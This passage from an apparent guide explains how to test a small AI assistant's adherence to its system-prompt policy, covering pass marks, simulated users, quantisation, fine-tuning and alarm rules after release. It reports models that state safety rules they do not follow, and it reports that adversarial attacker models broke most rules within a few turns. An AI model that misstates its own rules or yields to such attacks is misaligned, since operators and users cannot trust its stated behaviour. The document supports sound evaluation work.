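The calculations above assume that the company runs a test once and accepts the result. If an assistant violates its policy in 5% of replies on average, and the test allows at most three violations in 100 replies, the assistant has a 26% chance of passing. If the company runs the test up to five times, with new questions each time, and stops when the assistant passes, that chance rises to 78%. Choosing the pass mark after seeing the score, or dropping a rule on which the assistant did badly, also makes a poor assistant more likely to pass.

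A written plan should therefore state the questions, the number of runs, the scoring method and the pass mark. A pass mark of 100% would reject many good assistants. The table shows three tests that would each support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 1%. The last column gives the chance that an assistant with a true violation rate of 0.2% would pass.

| Violations allowed | Independent tests needed | Chance of passing |
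| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |

The company has to choose one row before testing. If it ran 299 tests and extended to 473 after finding one violation, an assistant with a 1% violation rate would have more than a 5% chance of passing.

Varshney and Yadav fixed their pass marks before each run and reported the ones they missed. To meet one mark, their trained model could lose at most 2 points on IFEval, but it lost 6.5. Neither averaged version met a combined mark for IFEval and withdrawn rules, and the researchers did not choose a winner afterwards.

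## Which tests do not establish adherence?

Several tests that developers commonly run measure something other than adherence, even if they have enough independent questions and a pass mark fixed in advance.

### Asking the assistant for its rules

The router company could ask its assistant to list its rules. A correct list shows that the rules reached the model, but not that the model follows them. This test is a quick way to catch a template that drops the system message.

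Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, tested whether four larger models followed the safety rules they stated. For each of 45 categories of harm, each model answered five questions, such as when it would refuse and whether a fictional or professional context would make a difference. Mittal then sent the models 450 harmful requests, 9,000 rewritten versions of them, and some harmless requests, all in new conversations. The consistency score is the share of replies that matched the stated rule, averaged over categories.

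| Model | Categories in which it claimed always to refuse | Harmful requests refused | Rewritten requests refused | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 45 | 56% | 19% | 0.245 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 of 45 | 66% | 14% | 0.294 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 of 45 | 67% | 23% | 0.545 |
| o4-mini | 20 of 45 | 94% | 75% | 0.800 |

The two models with the most frequent self-reports of always refusing had the lowest consistency scores. The score for o4-mini leaves out 13 categories for which its self-reports contained no testable rule.

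The refusal rates may be somewhat too low, because the software counted a substantial reply as compliance if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The audit also covers safety rules that models learned in training, not rules in a system prompt, and it includes no small models. In the StateWise experiments, which are closer to the router assistant's situation, the trained model usually listed the rules correctly but still followed withdrawn ones.

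### Scoring the quality of answers

Companies often score a customer-service assistant by how closely its replies resemble model answers, or by how good they seem to a reader. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju, 2026) used both methods to compare nine small models, fine-tuned on synthetic banking conversations, with three commercial models. A judge model rated 6,000 replies from each model on a 1-to-5 scale for four qualities: human-likeness, continuity with the conversation, tone and clarity, and suitability for the task.

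Llama 3.1 8B averaged 3.79, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Flash (3.77) and below GPT-4.1 (4.15). This suggests that a small model can write good customer-service replies, but none of the four qualities measures whether a reply follows a policy rule. If the router assistant gave clear, friendly instructions for a competitor's router, the reply could score well on all four and still break the scope rule. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates the two abilities in small models by giving them instructions that conflict with the usual goal of a familiar task.

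Similarity to a model answer is a worse guide to adherence. One common measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then doubles the number of words in that series and divides by the total number of words in both texts.

| Reply | Words shared in order | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Hold the reset button for thirty seconds." | 6 | 12/14 = 86% |
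| "Press reset and keep it pressed until ten seconds have passed." | 3 | 6/18 = 33% |

The first reply contradicts the manual and the second is correct. In the banking study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39% on ROUGE-L and GPT-4.1 scored 30%, although the judge preferred GPT-4.1. One likely reason for Llama's higher score is that the small models had been trained on answers in the same style as the test answers.

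### Asking one question at a time

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) tested 1,100 prohibitions from 300 policies across 30 industries, in both one-question and longer conversations. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to write the policies and to rate each reply from 1 (full adherence) to 5 (explicit violation). The table gives the share of violations rated 5.

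| Model | One question, policy removed | One question, with policy | After 2–4 permitted questions | Against a model trying to cause a violation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.7% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.7% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (not small) | 11.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o (not small) | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B explicitly broke the policy 3.9% of the time with the policy in its prompt and 12.7% of the time without it, so it would have passed 87% of the tests without a policy. A developer should therefore also run the same questions with the policy removed. The 3.9% rate counts only explicit violations, and counting ratings of 4 as well raises it to 12.4%.

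Asking a few permitted questions first doubled the violation rate for Llama 3.1 8B but made almost no difference for the other models. Single-question results may therefore hold in short, cooperative conversations for some models, but only a multi-turn test can show which ones. The conversations in this test were also much shorter than the 50-turn ones in which adherence fell for every small model tested.

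The last column shows how often deliberate attacks succeeded, not how conversation length affects adherence. An attacking model tried up to five strategies on each rule, in conversations of up to seven turns, and one success was enough to count the rule as broken. If the strategies succeeded independently, a rate of 76.8% would mean that each worked about 25% of the time. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters on a small sample of these conversations. Passing ordinary tests doesn't show that an assistant will follow its rules when people deliberately try to make it break them.

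### Off-topic questions and published benchmarks

A test with only off-topic questions can't distinguish an assistant that recognises its scope from one that often refuses, as Phi-4-mini's results in OffTopicEval showed.

Published benchmark questions may also be in a model's training data, in which case the model could do well on them without following new rules equally well. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-4o for their tests partly because OpenAI released it a month before the benchmark they used. When a newer model produced different results, they could not tell whether the cause was greater ability or exposure to the benchmark.

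Testing on recent material reduces the risk that a model saw the answers in training. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) tested models on biomedical articles published after the models' release, though it notes that related facts could have appeared earlier. The router company can write its own questions from its manual and keep them private. A model that does much better on a published benchmark than on new questions of the same kind may have memorised the benchmark, or the new questions may be harder. Even if the model has never seen a published benchmark, the benchmark measures adherence to someone else's policies rather than the company's.

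### Conversations with simulated users

Testing long conversations with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. Much of the evidence on drift comes from these simulated conversations, including the 50-turn ones.

Simulated users write differently from real ones. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) summarised what each user wanted in 1,000 real chatbot conversations, then gave the same tasks to seven user simulators. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. The six simulators based on ordinary chat models wrote between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, which was trained to imitate users, wrote 90.

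The simulated users also revealed more about themselves, gave more positive feedback and caused less confusion. A simulated customer with a router problem might state the model number, describe the lights and thank the assistant, while a real one might write "wifi dead again" and then complain that the answer was too long. The real customer's conversation gives the assistant more opportunities to guess at missing details or become casual, so testing only with simulated users could overestimate adherence.

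Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated and real users directly, on shop tasks such as returning an order. The assistant, based on GPT-4o, had to make the right changes in a database and give the customer the right information. They first changed only the model that played the user:

| Model playing the user | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% |
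| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The assistant was the same throughout, so a company that changed its simulator between two tests could mistake a difference of up to 9 points for a change in its assistant.

They then selected 18 tasks, on which the assistant's average success rate with simulated users was 50%, and gave them to people in the United States. With these people, the assistant succeeded 45.2% of the time. The averages are close because larger errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of real users. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of real users.

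Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They had run each one only five times, and a task that fails all five may well succeed on a later attempt. The selection doesn't explain the second difference, because the average across the whole benchmark was about 68%, so chance should have moved the 60% group slightly upwards. These results also measure task success rather than policy adherence, and GPT-4o isn't a small model. Still, simulated users seem better suited to finding failures than to estimating how often customers will see them.

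### Testing a different build

Developers often test a model at full precision and then release a smaller, quantised copy. Typical 4-bit quantisation rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels and stores a scale for each small block of parameters. The copy has the same name and runs with the same prompt, but it may follow rules less well.

The loss depends heavily on the method. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compared 13 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B. *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon* (2026) tested several versions of LFM2.5-8B-A1B. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) left the parameters of Qwen 2.5 7B unchanged and compressed its KV cache, where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The scores in the table come from IFEval and a similar benchmark, IFBench.

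| Model and change | Original | Compressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 78.9% | 73.9% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B, 4-bit (QuaRot with GPTQ) | about 52% | 40% to 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 6-bit cache | about 64% | 16.8% |

Q4_K_M, a common format for running models on personal computers, hardly affected either model. With the other 4-bit method, LFM2.5 lost more than a fifth of its score. A general-knowledge test would not have revealed this difference, because LFM2.5 lost only 3% to 5% of its score on such a test with both methods.

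Quantisation can degrade very small models much more. In *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), it cut Qwen-3 0.6B's function-calling accuracy from 62.3% to 16.8% with thinking off. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that the rate at which a 0.5-billion-parameter model invented software package names rose from 53.6% at full precision to 98.8% at 4 bits.

Compression can also make a model refuse more or less often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on harmful requests. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of them, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. In a different test, a 4-bit version of Qwen 2.5 3B produced harmful content more often than the original (24.2%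 compared with 18.0%). Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test.

Comparing individual replies can be misleading. In Kaya's study, between 65% and 93% of the 8-bit versions' replies differed in wording from the original's, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of requests. The overall rates did not change significantly, because the changes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. It is therefore better to compare rates with a paired test, such as McNemar's, than to treat every changed reply as damage.

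The method of counting refusals can distort the comparison too. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their original keyword list missed refusals that one family of models wrote with a curly apostrophe, and refusals that began after the first 200 characters. With a corrected list, refusals of harmful requests fell by an average of 4.7 points when the models were quantized to 4 bits. Harmful compliance, estimated with the help of human labels, rose by only 2.6 points, since a reply that doesn't refuse may still give no harmful help. If the router company uses code to find its referral sentence, it should check that the code accepts both kinds of apostrophe.

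### Testing before further training

Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on questions and answers, as a company might do with its manual, can severely damage its rule-following. After they trained SmolLM3 3B on 9,600 short questions and answers about biomedical articles, its accuracy on new questions rose by 21 percentage points, but its IFEval score fell from 71% to 9%.

The results were similar for three models and two subjects. The average IFEval score fell by 44.9 points, while the average on the MMLU exam questions fell by only 0.4. The models had learned to write short answers like those in the training data, and their median reply to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter to a friend, entirely in lower case, and the trained model wrote a single sentence that started with a capital letter.

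The router company could easily miss this damage, because the assistant would know the manual better and its shorter replies would meet the 120-word limit more often. But the share of prompts passed fell by at least 55 points for rules about format, required openings and endings, and combinations of rules, compared with 11 points for rules about length.

Shi and colleagues largely prevented the loss by having each original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training. During training, they kept the new model's token probabilities close to the original's on these answers. With this method, the average drop on IFEval was 2.6 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as without it. Harmless training data can affect safety too. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports this effect in Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B trained on ordinary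 instructions without any safety questions.

Each language needs its own test too, because Phi-4-mini's acceptance rate was much lower in Hindi. The final test should use the exact model file, cache settings, template and prompt that customers will get, in every language they will use.

### What to test again after release

Even when a test uses the exact product, its results apply only to the product and customers at that time. Patsakis and colleagues recommend numbering each version of a system prompt and repeating earlier tests after every edit to catch anything that has stopped working, a practice called regression testing. The same tests should be repeated when the model file or serving software changes.

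In the shop experiment, the assistant succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. If the second group became a larger share of the shop's customers, the overall success rate would fall even if the assistant stayed the same. Tests with simulated users could miss this drop because the simulated users were a poorer substitute for this group.

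Fixed probe questions help detect changes in the product. The company writes, say, 200 questions covering all five rules, including some multi-turn conversations, and runs them every month with the same settings. It then compares the results for each question with those from release. It should withhold some probes from the people who edit the prompt, who might otherwise improve the answers to those questions without improving adherence in general.

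The company may also want to check whether it is still using the same model. If it runs the model itself, it can compare the model file with the original. If an outside provider runs it, the company can send the same question repeatedly in both months and test whether the two sets of replies could come from the same model. A permutation test does this by pooling the replies, dividing them into two groups in every possible way, and counting how often the groups differ at least as much as the two months' replies do.

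Here are invented word counts for five replies to one question in each month:

| Month | Words in each reply | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | 62, 65, 66, 70, 71 | 66.8 |
| April | 80, 84, 85, 88, 90 | 85.4 |

There are 252 ways to divide ten replies into two labelled groups of five. Only the real division and its reverse produce averages at least 18.6 words apart. If nothing had changed, the chance of such a large difference would be 2/252, or 0.8%, so something probably has changed.

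The test doesn't show that the assistant has become worse, since all ten replies are under 120 words. A change in the provider's software could also cause the difference, even if the model hasn't changed. Finding no difference in length wouldn't rule out a change in tone or accuracy. The company could run the same test on other features, with a stricter cutoff to account for the extra comparisons. A positive result is a reason to rerun the adherence tests, but it can't replace them.

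Neither method shows how the assistant handles what customers are asking now. The company has to judge a random sample of live conversations to find that out. Reading only conversations that led to complaints would miss polite, convincing replies with invented facts.

### An alarm rule

Random samples vary from week to week, so the company needs a rule for when to investigate. Suppose 4% of replies broke the policy at release. Every week, the company picks 200 conversations at random, judges one random reply from each, and investigates if it finds at least 16 violations. It would expect eight if nothing had changed. With a true violation rate of *p*, the chance of an alarm is

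*P*(alarm) = Σ C(200, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from *k* = 16 to 200 and C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from 200.

| True violation rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% (no change) | 0.7% | 143 weeks |
| 5% | 4.4% | 23 weeks |
| 8% | 54% | 2 weeks |

The rule would cause a false alarm about once every three years. If the violation rate doubled, the rule would trigger an alarm within four weeks about 95% of the time, but it could easily miss a rise from 4% to 5% for months. The company could add a second rule that triggers an alarm when there are 125 or more violations in 13 weeks, or 2,600 replies. If the rate stayed at 4%, the company would expect 104 violations in that period, and the second rule would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time. If the rate rose to 5% and stayed there, the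 second rule would catch the rise about 69% of the time.

If a judge model counts the violations, the starting rate should be the share of replies that the same judge flagged at release. Changing the judge requires a new starting rate, because a stricter judge could set off the alarm even if the model's replies had not changed.

After an alarm, the company should rerun the fixed probes to help determine whether the product or customers' questions have changed. If the questions have changed, it should add some of the new ones to its tests.

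| Test | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the assistant for its rules | The rules reached the model, and it can repeat them. | It follows them. |
| Answer-quality scores | The replies resemble model answers or read well. | They keep to the policy. |
| Single questions | The assistant follows the policy in first replies to similar questions. | It does so later in a conversation. |
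| Off-topic questions alone | It declines a certain share of these questions. | It can tell them from in-scope questions. |
| A published benchmark | The model does well on that benchmark's questions. | It will follow a different policy, or do as well on questions it can't have seen. |
| Simulated users | The assistant can fail, or usually succeeds, with these simulated users. | It will have the same adherence rate with real customers. |
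| Tests of another build | That build follows the policy at the measured rate. | The released build does too. |
| Any test with ordinary requests | The assistant copes with ordinary use of the kind tested. | It can withstand deliberate attempts to make it break its rules. |
| Fixed probe questions after release | Adherence on these questions has or hasn't changed measurably. | The assistant handles customers' new questions. |
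| A statistical test of two sets of replies | The replies probably differ in the measured feature. | Adherence has improved or worsened. |
| Judged random samples of live conversations | Customers saw about this rate of violations in that period. | Rare violations never happen, or the rate will stay the same. |
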